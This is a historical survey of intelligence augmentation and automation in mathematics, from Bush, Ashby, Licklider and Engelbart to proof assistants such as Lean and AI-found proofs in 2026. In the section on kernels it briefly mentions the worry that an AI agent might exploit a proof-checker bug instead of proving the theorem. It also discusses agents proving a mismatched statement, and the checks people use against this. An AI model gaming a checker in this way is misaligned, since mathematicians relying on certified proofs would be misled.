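# Intelligence Augmentation and Automation in Mathematics: Computers as Aids to Mathematicians and as Provers, 1945 to 2026

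## What it means to augment a mathematician or to automate the work

Intelligence augmentation, or intelligence amplification, means using a machine to increase what a person can understand, decide or solve. Automation means using a machine to do a task so that no person has to. Developers of mathematical software have pursued both aims, with programs that manipulate formulas, programs that check proofs and, most recently, AI systems that find proofs.

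A program that automates a task does not necessarily augment the person using it. For example, a program that multiplies out brackets automates that work for everyone who uses it. It augments a researcher who wants to know whether a very long expression equals zero, because she can now test a dozen candidates in an afternoon and so attempt problems that used to be hopeless. It does not augment a pupil whose homework was to learn to multiply out brackets, because he gets the right answers without learning how to do it.

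It also matters how much of the job the machine takes. When a program takes over a small step, the person has more time for the rest of the work. The computer scientist John McCarthy defended proof-checking programs on this ground in a passage reprinted in *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, by Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk. He argued that a computer will do more work on each step than a human reader is willing to do, so a person writing for a computer can take fewer, longer steps. When the program does the whole task, from the question to the finished proof, the person may have nothing left to do except receive the result.

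Even extensive automation can augment a mathematician, though. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Mitchell Taylor (2026) explains how to use a commercial AI model to help verify one's own research papers in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The theorems and arguments are still Taylor's, and Taylor gains an assurance of their correctness that few authors used to have.

*The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) described a "duality of augmentation and automation" and expected AI mainly to augment the working mathematician for the foreseeable future. Fifteen months later, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. That forecast now looks much less safe. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) starts from the possibility of mathematics without human participation and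 argues that people would still have reason to keep their intellectual traditions going, as stewardship that each generation carries out for the next. A reader who cares only about having the theorems need not accept this argument.

### Four questions

Calling a system "augmenting" or "automating" therefore settles little until one knows who did what. Four questions bring that out:

1. Who chooses the problem?
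2. Who supplies the ideas?
3. Who or what checks the result?
4. What can the person understand or do afterwards?

Choosing problems seems to be the part of mathematics least likely to be automated. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) argues that the human role is to pose questions and draw new understanding from the answers. The paper concedes that a system trained on existing mathematics could produce conjectures of the right form, and that a prover could then prove them. It objects that such a system would be estimating what some fixed group of mathematicians would judge interesting, and that mathematicians have never chosen their direction that way. The objection has some force against a machine that works alone. It has less against a machine that offers a hundred conjectures to a person who picks one, an arrangement that both automates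 part of the work and augments the mathematician.

Ideas are harder to attribute because the line between an idea and routine work shifts. *AI Mathematician as a Partner in Advancing Mathematical Discovery* (2025) describes a project in homogenisation theory, which derives the large-scale behaviour of finely mixed materials. The researchers found the AI strongest at breaking problems down, searching the literature and adapting known methods, while they contributed expertise and judgement, though this finding covers only one problem and the systems of 2025.

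Checking a proof means determining whether the argument is valid and, separately, whether it proves the theorem people wanted. A mathematician who learns a machine's method can use it on the next problem. Citing the theorem without learning the method is also useful, because the mathematician can still build on the result.

### A small theorem

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into another element of the set. The positive and negative whole numbers with zero form a group under addition. Three rules are enough to define one:

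- Associativity: (a · b) · c = a · (b · c).
- Left identity: there is an element e with e · a = a for every a.
- Left inverse: every a has a partner a′ with a′ · a = e.

In many groups a · b differs from b · a, so the rules do not directly give a · a′ = e, with the inverse on the right. That needs a proof. Write a″ for the left inverse of a′. Makarius, in *Theory Group_Notepad*, a file for the proof assistant Isabelle, gets from a · a′ to e in eight steps:

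| Step | Expression | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| | a · a′ | |
| 1 | = e · (a · a′) | left identity |
| 2 | = (e · a) · a′ | associativity |
| 3 | = ((a″ · a′) · a) · a′ | left inverse, for a′ |
| 4 | = (a″ · (a′ · a)) · a′ | associativity |
| 5 | = (a″ · e) · a′ | left inverse, for a |
| 6 | = a″ · (e · a′) | associativity |
| 7 | = a″ · a′ | left identity |
| 8 | = e | left inverse, for a′ |

On paper, a mathematician would drop the brackets, since associativity makes them irrelevant, and write the remaining five steps on one line: aa′ = eaa′ = a″a′aa′ = a″ea′ = a″a′ = e. Only the step that turns e into a″a′ takes some ingenuity, because the expression has to get longer before it can get shorter.

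It is also easy to make a mistake at a″ea′ by removing the e on the grounds that a″e = a″. The result is correct, but this step uses e as a right identity, and the three rules only establish e as a left identity. Most human readers would let this mistake pass. (It is true that e is a right identity, and this follows from the theorem: a · e = a · (a′ · a) = (a · a′) · a = e · a = a.)

### Formal proof and the programs that handle it

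A formal proof is written in a precise logical language, and every step follows a fixed rule, so a program can check it. The eight-step version above is close to a formal proof, unlike the one-line version. Formalisation is the translation of ordinary mathematics, including definitions and statements as well as proofs, into such a language. The work has been slow. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), the mathematician Thomas Hales reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and some 500,000 lines. That length is hard to reconcile with McCarthy's hope of shorter proofs. Autoformalisation is formalisation done by an AI. Hales reports that Anthropic's autoformalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem produced 13 million lines in 11 days.

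An automated theorem prover searches for a formal proof by itself, given axioms and a statement. A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, lets a person build a formal proof while the machine checks it. The boundary is loose. Harrison and colleagues describe a spectrum of interactive systems, from programs that only check detailed human proofs to powerful provers that need only some guidance. Lean is the proof assistant most popular with mathematicians. Its shared library, mathlib, holds nearly 300,000 theorems by Hales's count, and a user can cite any of them instead of proving it again.

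People usually write a formal proof by working backwards rather than typing it symbol by symbol. *Mathematics in the Age of the Turing Machine* (2013) explains how the user starts from a goal, the statement to prove, and uses commands called tactics to reduce it to simpler goals until none remain. The most common tactic in the proof assistant HOL Light is rewriting, which uses a known equation a = b to replace an a in the goal with b. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) explains that the method is sound because solving every goal a tactic leaves is guaranteed to solve the original goal.

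Tactics can be complicated programs and contain bugs. This does little harm, because a proof assistant such as Lean passes the finished proof to its kernel, the small part of the program that checks every step and the only part a user has to trust. The kernel can have bugs too, and in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them, they turned up a number in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recommends exporting a proof and running it through several independently written checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share a mistake. Breitner, who works on Lean, had heard people worry that an AI agent might exploit a kernel bug instead of proving the theorem, but had not seen an agent try this unless asked to.

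A proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether a statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives two lines of Lean that seem to express Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts the lines as a meaningful statement, but it counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Trying to prove it would soon reveal the mistake. A misstatement that happened to be true and easy to prove would be more dangerous, because only a person who reads the statement with the real theorem in mind is likely to catch it.

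### Four ways to divide the work

Suppose first that a person writes out the eight steps and a program only checks them. At step 3 the checker compares two expressions, finds that e has become a″ · a′, and confirms that this is the left-inverse rule with a′ in place of a. If the writer takes the tempting short cut at a″ · e, the checker finds no rule that fits and stops. The work is tedious, but the person has chosen the problem and supplied the idea, and afterwards knows every line of the proof. The program augments the person's work because it can show them that they were relying on a fact they had not proved.

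A person who steers a proof assistant can work at a higher level. In a Lean teaching file that Buzzard shared as kbuzzard (2020), the first goal is to derive a · e = a and a · a′ = e from the three left-hand rules. The file opens with a lemma on left cancellation: if a · x = a · y, then x = y. To prove a · e = a, the user applies the lemma with a′, which changes the goal to a′ · (a · e) = a′ · a, and then rewrites both sides to e. For the main theorem, the same step changes a · a′ = e into a′ · (a · a′) = a′ · e. Both sides reduce to a′, the right-hand side by the result just proved. The person chooses to cancel a′ from the left, while tactics do the regrouping and the kernel checks it. The user learns a reusable method, but may not have looked at every intermediate expression.

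An automated prover needs only the three rules and the goal. It typically assumes that the goal is false, so that some element c has c · c′ ≠ e, and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. In *CRT-Aided Semi-Automated Mathematics*, Bennett, Easton and colleagues (1967) had their program SAM V attack this same example in this way. A successful search might first derive x′ · (x · y) = y from the three rules. Substituting x′ for x and x for y gives x″ · e = x. Hence x · y = (x″ · e) · y = x″ · (e · y) = x″ · y. In particular, c · c′ = c″ · c′ = e, which contradicts the assumption.

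Here a person chose the problem and the axioms, and the search produced the proof, along with many consequences that the proof did not use. Trust in the result depends on the prover's own code unless the prover prints a proof that a separate checker can read. A person can study the printout of a proof this size in a minute and find a rather elegant argument, but nobody will do that for a proof that passes through ten thousand equations. Automation does not always remove the person's work either. Harrison and colleagues point out that problems barely within a prover's reach can demand "heroic efforts of tuning", which take time that might be better spent in an interactive system.

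Finally, the person might ask an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results. For a textbook theorem it will write out a standard proof at once, in words or in Lean. Somebody has to read a proof in words and look for errors such as the trap at a″ · e. If the proof is in Lean, the kernel can check the steps, but somebody still has to check that the statement is the intended one. Lean's library already includes the right-inverse law for its ordinary notion of a group, so an agent could state the theorem for an ordinary group and prove it in one line by citing that law. The proof would be valid but would not answer the question. The statement has to start from the three left-hand equations, from which Mathlib's *Minimal Axioms for a Group* constructs the full structure.

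This kind of mismatch happens in practice. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Buzzard's Xena post, the code for some 38 of those does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The official Lean manual puts unreviewed AI proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends that a person write the statement in a separate, trusted file. The comparator tool then builds the agent's proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and checks that it proves exactly that statement.

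At the end of this process, the person who asked may know only that the theorem is true. In the group example they can choose to learn more, since the proof is short and the agent will explain it. With the Riemann hypothesis, nobody had that choice at first. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified Alpöge's 17 million lines one day after their release. Experts had already vetted the statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. An explanation of its ideas was still to come. Rubinstein (2026) worked with three AI systems to write *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, a guide to help human readers study the proof. A day after the certification, the draft ran to 265 pages and still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

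## Computers as aids to thought: Bush, Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart, 1945 to 1963

In *As We May Think*, published in *The Atlantic Monthly* in July 1945, the American engineer Vannevar Bush discussed which parts of a mathematician's work a machine could take over (Bush, 1945). He had coordinated some six thousand scientists in war research and was looking for a peacetime task for them. He proposed that they build machines to help people use the scientific record, which had grown too large for anyone to read.

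Bush began by separating creative thought from repetitive thought. Adding a column of figures is repetitive, and machines already did it. He argued that the same is true of combining facts by any established logical procedure. The creative part ends once a person has selected the data and the procedure, and a machine can do the rest.

Bush described a mathematician as someone skilled in symbolic logic who, above all, has intuitive judgement about which manipulations to carry out. He thought mathematicians should leave everything else to a machine, as a driver leaves the engine to propel the car. They are often bad at handling figures, he wrote, and need not even be quick at transforming equations by calculus. In the proof that a · a′ = e, for instance, Bush would have the mathematician decide at each step which of the three rules to apply and to which part of the expression, and have the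 machine rewrite the expression. A person who picks tactics in a proof assistant works in much this way, though some tactics now choose the rules as well.

Bush also imagined a logic machine made of relays. The user would feed in premises and turn a crank, and the machine would produce valid conclusions one after another. Such a machine would be of limited use because Bush gave it no way to pick out the valuable conclusions. The three group rules alone yield infinitely many true equations, nearly all of them worthless. Bush paid more attention to the problem of notation. Mathematical symbolism had developed haphazardly, and he expected that mathematicians would need a new symbolism before machines could transform their formulas. Formal languages eventually met that need, though translating mathematics into them stayed slow for decades.

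The best-known idea in the article is the memex, a desk that holds a personal library on microfilm. Its owner can link any two items so that one calls up the other, and can build long trails of linked items. Bush's example is a reader who wants to know why the short Turkish bow outdid the English longbow in the Crusades, and who links histories, textbooks on elasticity and a page of handwritten analysis. The reader chooses the question, makes every link and draws the conclusion, while the desk only makes the material quick to reach. Bush hoped students would inherit a teacher's trails as well as the results, and so see how the teacher reached them.

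### Ashby's amplifier

The term "intelligence amplifier" goes back to the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. In *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, Ashby (1956) wanted a machine that could solve problems beyond any human intellect. Intelligence tests had found nobody with an IQ above 200, so he saw little point in looking for a cleverer person, just as the Romans would have gained little by breeding stronger slaves. He noted that a modern workman commands a thousand horsepower, although his own muscles supply about a tenth of one. An amplifier with the same ratio would turn an IQ of 100 into an IQ of a million.

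To design such a machine, Ashby treated intelligence as selection. He thought new ideas were easy to generate. A child doodling at random might write cos²x + sin²x = 1. If each of the 13 symbols could be any of 50 signs, there are 50¹³, or about 2⁷³, strings of that length. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, read as a code, spell out this equation more than a hundred thousand times a second. But the child lacks the ability to reject cos²x + sin²x = 2. With some mathematical experience, the child writes fewer things and selects better.

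Ashby argued that a machine can make a larger selection than its designer did, because selection can happen in two stages. Suppose he wants a plumber and knows of two, Brown and Green. Choosing Green is a selection between two possibilities, or one bit. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification* gives an example from chess. A programmer who lists all the good moves gets a program no better than its author, but a program that computes more alternatives and remembers which ones succeeded can overtake its author.

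Ashby's design applies the same idea to problems in general. The designer specifies a condition, and a device makes random changes until the condition holds. His small working example, the homeostat, drew on some 300,000 random settings to find one that held four needles steady at the centre.

Mathematics suits this scheme unusually well because a proof checker can supply the test, but the search is very large. A device that read a billion random strings a second would take about 300,000 years, on average, to find Ashby's 13-symbol equation, and most proofs are far longer. Ashby saw the problem and discussed ways to reduce the number of combinations. His argument still shows that a machine can find what its designer could not, given a test and a manageable search.

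In Ashby's scheme, a person states the condition a solution must meet and then waits. Ashby described the search as running without further input from the designer, who need not understand why the answer works. "Intelligence amplification" later became another name for augmentation, but Ashby's amplifier automates the problem-solving.

### Licklider's partnership

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted the person to stay involved throughout. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) gave the partnership two aims, one of which was to bring computers into what he called formulative thinking. The computers of the time solved problems that somebody had already formulated in full, and a run stopped if it reached a case the programmer had not foreseen. Many problems are hard to think through in advance, and some cannot be stated without a computer's help. Licklider thought people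 would make more progress on such problems by guided trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in their reasoning as they went. In mathematics, this work comes before there is a theorem to prove, when someone tries out a statement, finds a counterexample and changes the statement.

Licklider's other aim was speed. He imagined a commander who formulates a problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and receives twenty feet of printed numbers a week later, after the battle is over. To think with a computer as with a colleague, a person would need answers within the same conversation.

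In Licklider's division of the work, people would set the goals, ask the questions, propose hypotheses, fix the criteria and judge the results. They would also handle rare events and fill in wherever the program had no applicable routine. The computer would turn hypotheses into models and test them against data, run simulations, transform figures, plot graphs and, in a secondary role, do some pattern recognition. But Licklider said only that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he expected the two contributions to be hard to separate in many operations. For example, both partners might recall useful precedents, and the computer might then suggest what the person already felt was right. It may be similarly hard to tell who supplied the ideas in a joint proof.

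Licklider also saw that people give each other goals, whereas a computer had to be told each step. He described two ways around this. Programmers could write programs that found their own way to a goal, or they could build a stock of routines that a user could call by name and combine on the spot. He thought the second approach simpler and unduly neglected. Today's AI agents come close to the first approach, and tactics in a proof assistant come close to the second.

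Licklider contrasted the partnership he proposed with two existing arrangements. In the first, which the engineer J. D. North had called "mechanically extended man", the person supplies all the initiative and the machine extends an arm or an eye. In the second, designers try to automate everything, fall short, and leave human operators to do what the machine cannot. Licklider suggested that North might call such systems "humanly extended machines", and observed that the people in them are there more to help than to be helped. A mathematician who spends weeks tuning an automated prover so that it can finish a proof is in something like this position, as is one whose only remaining job is to check that an AI agent has proved the right statement.

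Licklider's evidence that people needed a computer as a partner came from a record of his own work. He had found no time-and-motion study of technical thinking, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating, plotting graphs or teaching an assistant to plot them. Once he spent several hours converting six sets of results on how well people understand speech against noise, because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. When the figures were comparable, he saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also admitted that he had chosen which problems to attempt more by clerical feasibility than by intellectual ability.

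Licklider studied only himself, so his results can show that such a working life exists but not how common it is. He knew his sample was inadequate and hoped he was not typical. Keeping records soon became his main activity, and he had to give up the detail he had planned. Nobody else checked how he sorted his hours. A pure mathematician would also spend much less time plotting experimental data than he did.

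His argument, however, does not depend on the exact figure. If machines had taken over the whole 85 per cent, he could have done the same thinking in about a seventh of the time, and even if the true share were only half, he would have doubled his speed. A more serious doubt is whether preparation and thinking can be separated so clearly. Someone who plots points by hand for an hour may notice things they would miss in a finished graph, but a diary of this kind would record that hour as clerical.

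### An interim of "10 or 500" years

Licklider did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would one day outdo the human brain in most of the functions then thought to be unique to it. As evidence he cited Herbert Gelernter's program for proving theorems in plane geometry, which worked at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and made similar errors, along with programs that played chess or recognised patterns. He therefore conceded that machines would dominate in the distant future, partly to avoid an argument with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", a group in which he included himself.

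In the meantime, Licklider argued, people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. If the partnership took five years to develop, that left fifteen to use it. The fifteen "may be 10 or 500", he wrote, but he expected those years to be intellectually the most creative and exciting in human history.

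That range is so wide that almost nothing could have refuted it. But Licklider's case needed only an interim long enough to justify the work of building the systems, and he was right about that. By 2026 the interim had lasted about four times as long as his fifteen years, counting from the end of his five years of development. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released in November 2026, found with Claude, is a reason to ask whether the interim is now ending in mathematics.

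### Engelbart's augmented human

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute in California, made augmentation into a research programme. Engelbart, in *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), started from the observation that people who function well in a modern society are already heavily augmented. Nobody solves a hard problem with a bare brain. The solver is a trained human being together with three things:

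- artifacts, the physical objects with which people handle materials and symbols;
- language, the concepts into which a person divides the world and the symbols attached to them;
- methodology, the procedures and strategies with which a person organises the work.

Engelbart used the term "H-LAM/T system" for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. A computer would be one more artifact in the system.

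People can take only small steps, so they can solve a large problem only if it is broken into steps of the right size. Engelbart called the result a hierarchy of processes. Writing a memo, for example, consists of planning, developing the subject matter, composing the text, producing a copy and distributing it, and each of these consists of smaller processes, down to single pencil strokes. A person carries out some processes alone, an artifact carries out others, and the rest involve both. Knowing which process to use next is a further skill, which he called the executive capability. A mathematician who breaks a theorem into lemmas builds a hierarchy of this kind and needs the same skill to work through it.

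A change at one level can spread through the whole hierarchy. Engelbart's example is an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that reads a typed line and makes the machine type it again. At first this only saves retyping. But once a draft is easy to rearrange, a writer can put down thoughts in any order and sort them later, which makes it practical to follow more complicated lines of thought and to keep working files that were previously too much trouble. These new habits make other changes worthwhile at both lower and higher levels. If Engelbart was right, a count of hours saved, such as Licklider's 85 per cent, underestimates what a tool can do, because the work itself will also change.

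In a simple test of the idea, Engelbart made a tool worse instead of better. He and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and wrote with it. The writing was slower and less precise, hurrying made the letters bigger, and writing a passage twice tired the hand and arm. Engelbart then asked how civilisation would have developed if this had been the best writing tool available. He suggested that records, and with them commerce and government, would have taken a different form, and that the effort would have discouraged people from long calculations and carefully reasoned written arguments.

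Engelbart's demonstration of tying a brick to a pencil showed only that a clumsy pencil makes writing clumsy. His claims about civilisation were conjecture, as he more or less acknowledged. He was illustrating what he called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, that the means by which people handle symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work, and he asked readers to assume it for the sake of discussion. A better argument for the hypothesis is his remark that someone who had never seen writing could not have predicted long division.

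People joked during Engelbart's study that he was trying to build an "intelligence amplifier". He at first rejected Ashby's term because he was not trying to raise anyone's native intelligence. He later accepted it, taking the amplified intelligence to belong to the whole system of a person and their tools, language and methods. Engelbart's amplifier therefore includes the person, unlike Ashby's machine, which could run without its designer once started.

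The machine could still take the lead at times. In a fictional demonstration in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a researcher named Joe asks the computer to help define a new concept. The computer asks him a series of questions, then produces a name and a definition in a special language more precise than English, which he can take apart and improve. The computer, which Joe's team calls the Clerk, can also check whether a new statement is inconsistent with the rest of an argument. These exchanges anticipate much of what people now do with proof assistants and AI models. The figures in the story, such as three augmented people doing perhaps ten times as well as three unaided ones, are invented.

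Engelbart wanted to augment computer programmers first, and gave nine reasons. Among them, programmers can tackle large, realistic problems alone, their material has an unambiguous form that a computer can process, and an experimenter can judge the result by whether the program works. Augmentation researchers also write programs themselves, so every improvement would help them make the next one. He recommended letting a group of four to six people improve their own tools, and bringing in more formal scientific method only if no gains were obvious after a year or so. Formal proofs also have an unambiguous form and a strict test, but Engelbart left mathematics to others. *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (Engelbart, 1963), a shorter published version, credits the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam with a detailed account of the kinds of mathematical work that close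 interaction with a computer could aid.

### Whether augmentation ends

In his research plan, Engelbart made no concession like Licklider's. He thought the first group's work could probably "spiral upwards indefinitely". He also expected improvements in machines to continue "into the unlimited future", with each one contributing to better augmentation systems, so a more intelligent computer would be just a better artifact for people to use. In his introduction, he wrote that progress would stop only when every discipline that could contribute had come to a standstill.

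That answer seems too easy, because a computer that chose the problem, found the idea and checked the proof would leave the human in the system with nothing to contribute, and Engelbart gave no argument that this could not happen. But he measured success differently. Licklider's interim ends when machines make the main intellectual advances alone. Engelbart defined augmentation as an increase in a person's ability to gain comprehension as well as to reach solutions, and a person can still want to understand a proof that a machine found unaided. A computer that delivered good theorems nobody understood would have succeeded only in part by Engelbart's measure, though completely by Ashby's.

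### The story of two camps

Historians and admirers of Engelbart have often described his approach to computing as the one that lost. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2015), the journalist John Markoff contrasted two laboratories near Stanford University, John McCarthy's, which pursued artificial intelligence, and Engelbart's, which pursued augmentation. According to the article *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*, Engelbart wanted "augmentation not automation", and the computer industry mostly ignored this vision for more than 30 years. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* likewise complains that research and the market fell far short of the potential he had laid out, though this view is to be expected from an institute that promotes his ideas.

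The same historical article reports that Engelbart invented the mouse and window-style displays, and that the industry spent some 20 years implementing ideas he had first demonstrated in the 1960s without realising they were his. Judged by the tools on people's desks, augmentation did rather well. His supporters have a better case about the rest of his system, because companies sold the tools without the changes in language, methods and training that he thought had to accompany them.

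The evidence suggests that augmentation and artificial intelligence were not two hostile camps in the early 1960s. Licklider, who described himself as an enthusiast for artificial intelligence, went on to run a computing programme at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. According to History of Information's *Douglas Engelbart Issues "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, Engelbart's 1962 report led Licklider to fund Engelbart's laboratory. Engelbart named artificial intelligence among the disciplines that augmentation research should borrow from, and sent his report to Edward Feigenbaum, a leading researcher in that field, as well as to Bush and Ashby. McCarthy had co-edited the volume that contained Ashby's paper on an intelligence amplifier, and his defence of proof-checking programs is an argument for augmentation.

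## The first theorem-proving programs and the first with a human in charge, 1954 to 1974

In 1954 the American logician Martin Davis programmed a vacuum-tube computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton to decide whether statements about adding whole numbers were true. Davis later wrote that its great triumph was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Nearly everyone who wrote a theorem prover in the next ten years also wanted the machine to find the whole proof. A smaller group wanted a mathematician to work alongside the machine, and in 1966 one of their programs helped answer an open question in algebra.

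### Provers that worked alone

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw first described their Logic Theorist in 1956. They gave it early theorems to prove from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. These theorems are about statements built with "not", "or" and "implies". Theorem 2.45, for example, is that if "P or Q" is false, then P is false.

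The program worked backwards from its goal. If the goal was B and it already had a theorem of the form "A implies B", it took A as a new goal. If the goal was "A implies C" and it had "A implies B", it tried to prove "B implies C". These methods were heuristics, rules of thumb that often lead to a proof but can miss one. To reach theorem 2.45, a program of this kind has to select two earlier theorems (that P implies "P or Q", and that "P implies Q" implies "not Q implies not P") and find the right substitution.

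The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85. The same article ranks the program's skill at proof with that of a gifted human, which goes too far, since the program failed on 14 elementary theorems, mostly because it ran out of time or memory. It took 12 minutes to prove theorem 2.45 and stopped without a proof after 23 minutes on theorem 2.31, which regroups "P or (Q or R)" as "(P or Q) or R".

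The logician Hao Wang thought the whole approach wasteful. In *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960), Wang described a method for the same theorems that hardly needs to search. It uses lines with an arrow in the middle, which mean that if everything on the left is true, then at least one thing on the right is true. Each step removes one logical word. For theorem 2.45 it goes as follows:

| Line | What changed |
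|---|---|
| not (P or Q) → not P | the theorem |
| → not P, (P or Q) | a "not" on the left disappears when its statement moves to the right |
| P → (P or Q) | a "not" on the right disappears when its statement moves to the left |
| P → P, Q | an "or" on the right becomes a comma |

The last line has P on both sides, so it must be true, and so must the theorem. Every step shortens the problem, so the procedure always stops. If it stops at a line with no letter on both sides, that line gives a counterexample.

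Wang ran the method on an IBM 704 in the summer of 1958. The machine proved more than 200 theorems of *Principia* in under three minutes of calculation, or 37 minutes including reading and printing. Theorem 2.45 took about three seconds. Newell, Shaw and Simon had argued against automatic procedures of this sort, saying they would need thousands of years to prove that theorem. Wang replied that they had failed to kill a chicken with a butcher's knife, and that they had compared their own approach with a particularly inefficient procedure.

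Wang was right about this branch of logic. But no procedure can decide every statement of ordinary number theory, and Wang accepted that programs would need partial strategies there. Newell, Shaw and Simon were also interested in how people solve problems, and speed is a poor test of that. A further program of Wang's, for theorems that also contain "all" and "some", proved 139 out of 158. His most telling finding was that every theorem of this kind in *Principia* belongs to a simple class that a machine can decide, which made the book a much easier test than it looked.

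Herbert Gelernter's program, which Taylor & Francis dates to 1959, proved theorems of elementary plane geometry. It too worked backwards, but it also had a diagram, given as coordinates for the points. To prove two line segments equal, it might look for two congruent triangles that contain them. Most pairs of triangles in the diagram are plainly not congruent, so the program could drop those pairs without attempting a proof. Pupils also use diagrams to rule out false leads, though a diagram can't prove a theorem.

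In 1965 the logician J. A. Robinson published the resolution rule, which became the basis of most provers for years afterwards. It combines two statements and cancels the part on which they contradict each other:

1. x is not a multiple of 4, or x is even.
2. 12 is a multiple of 4.

Putting 12 for x makes the first half of line 1 the denial of line 2. Resolution cancels the two and leaves "12 is even". In general, the rule uses the least specific substitution that makes a part of one statement the denial of a part of another, found by a step called unification, and joins whatever remains of the two statements. A resolution prover starts from the denial of the theorem, as in the group example, and reaches a contradiction when nothing remains. Here the denial, "12 is not even", cancels "12 is even" and leaves nothing.

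A computer thus needs one rule where a logic textbook has many, and the method is complete, meaning that it will find a proof if one exists, given unlimited time and memory. J Strother Moore recalls in *Theorem Proving for Verification* how little this could mean in practice. In the early 1970s, he and Robert Boyer used resolution at Edinburgh to prove facts about lists, the basic data of many computer programs. They could prove that joining an empty list to a list X gives X. They could not prove that joining three lists gives the same result however they are grouped, because that needs induction (showing that a claim holds for the simplest case and that, if it holds for one case, it holds for the next). They gave up resolution and wrote a prover with induction built in.

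### The forecast of 1958

In 1958, Simon and Newell forecast in *Operations Research* that within ten years computers would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem and win the world chess championship.

The forecast had not come true by 1968, and did so only decades later. Perhaps the nearest thing was the lattice theorem of 1966 described below, a new result that a person and a program produced together, but that was of interest mainly to specialists. The Formal Reasoning Project (1975), a group in John McCarthy's circle at Stanford, reported that its colleague David Luckham had used provers to find some results of mathematical interest before any human proved them. It still thought such programs a long way from human reasoning power. Boyer and Moore (1983), in *Proof-Checking, Theorem-Proving, and Program Verification*, judged that most mathematicians would consider the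 proofs found by the programs of the day trivial.

Part of the difficulty was that to "discover" theorems, a program had to judge which ones were worth keeping. Wang had written a program that formed logical formulas and kept the theorems it classed as non-trivial. In an hour it formed and tested about 14,000 formulas and kept about 1,000. Wang was disappointed that it had thrown out far too few. Bush's logic machine would have had the same trouble. Wang suggested that a theorem is "deep" if its statement is short and all its proofs are long, but he doubted that anyone could easily write down a rule for predicting which new ideas would turn out to be central.

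### Filling the gaps in human proofs

Wang originally wanted to feed the machine textbooks, such as Hardy and Wright on number theory, and have it fill the gaps in their proofs. The theorems of *Principia* were preparation, since the machine had to handle the logic before it could fill gaps. He expected computers to become useful to mathematicians sooner by formalising and checking outlines of proofs than by proving new theorems. He thought a machine might eventually expand an abstract into a technical paper, or a paper into a textbook.

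McCarthy hoped proof checking would do more than save steps. In a 1961 passage that Harrison and colleagues quote, he predicted that a checker combined with methods for finding proofs would let mathematicians "try out ideas for proofs that are still quite vague". A checker alone can only accept or reject a finished step, so a mathematician with a rough idea needs a program that can also test whether the idea leads to a proof. On this view, automating the small steps makes augmentation possible.

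McCarthy's student Paul Abrahams tried to build part of this. *The Proofchecker* (1961) describes a program meant eventually to check proofs as they appear in textbooks, by turning each step into a sequence of formal steps. By then Abrahams had programmed most of the formal rules but none of the heuristics that the plan depended on to fill gaps in the proofs. The finished program checked a number of theorems from *Principia*, but Harrison and colleagues judged that it hardly met its original goal.

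### SAM: a mathematician at the screen

The first sustained attempt to have a mathematician and a prover work together was SAM (Semi-Automated Mathematics). James Bennett, James Guard and others at the Applied Logic Corporation in Princeton developed six versions. ARPA sponsored the work from June 1963, while Licklider was running its computing programme. In their final report on SAM VI, Bennett and colleagues wrote that the computer's basic role was to give the mathematician as much help as possible, and contrasted this with the usual attempts to have a computer find proofs unaided.

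| Version | Computer | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| SAM I | IBM 1620 | The program handled simple logic, and the user stepped in to get the shortest proofs |
| SAM II | IBM 1620 | The user built the whole proof, and the program checked the steps and drew basic consequences |
| SAM III | IBM 1620 | A routine called AUTO-LOGIC began to fill in elementary steps |
| SAM IV | IBM 7040 | AUTO-LOGIC took longer steps |
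| SAM V | PDP-6 | AUTO-LOGIC ran continuously while the user watched and steered it on a screen |
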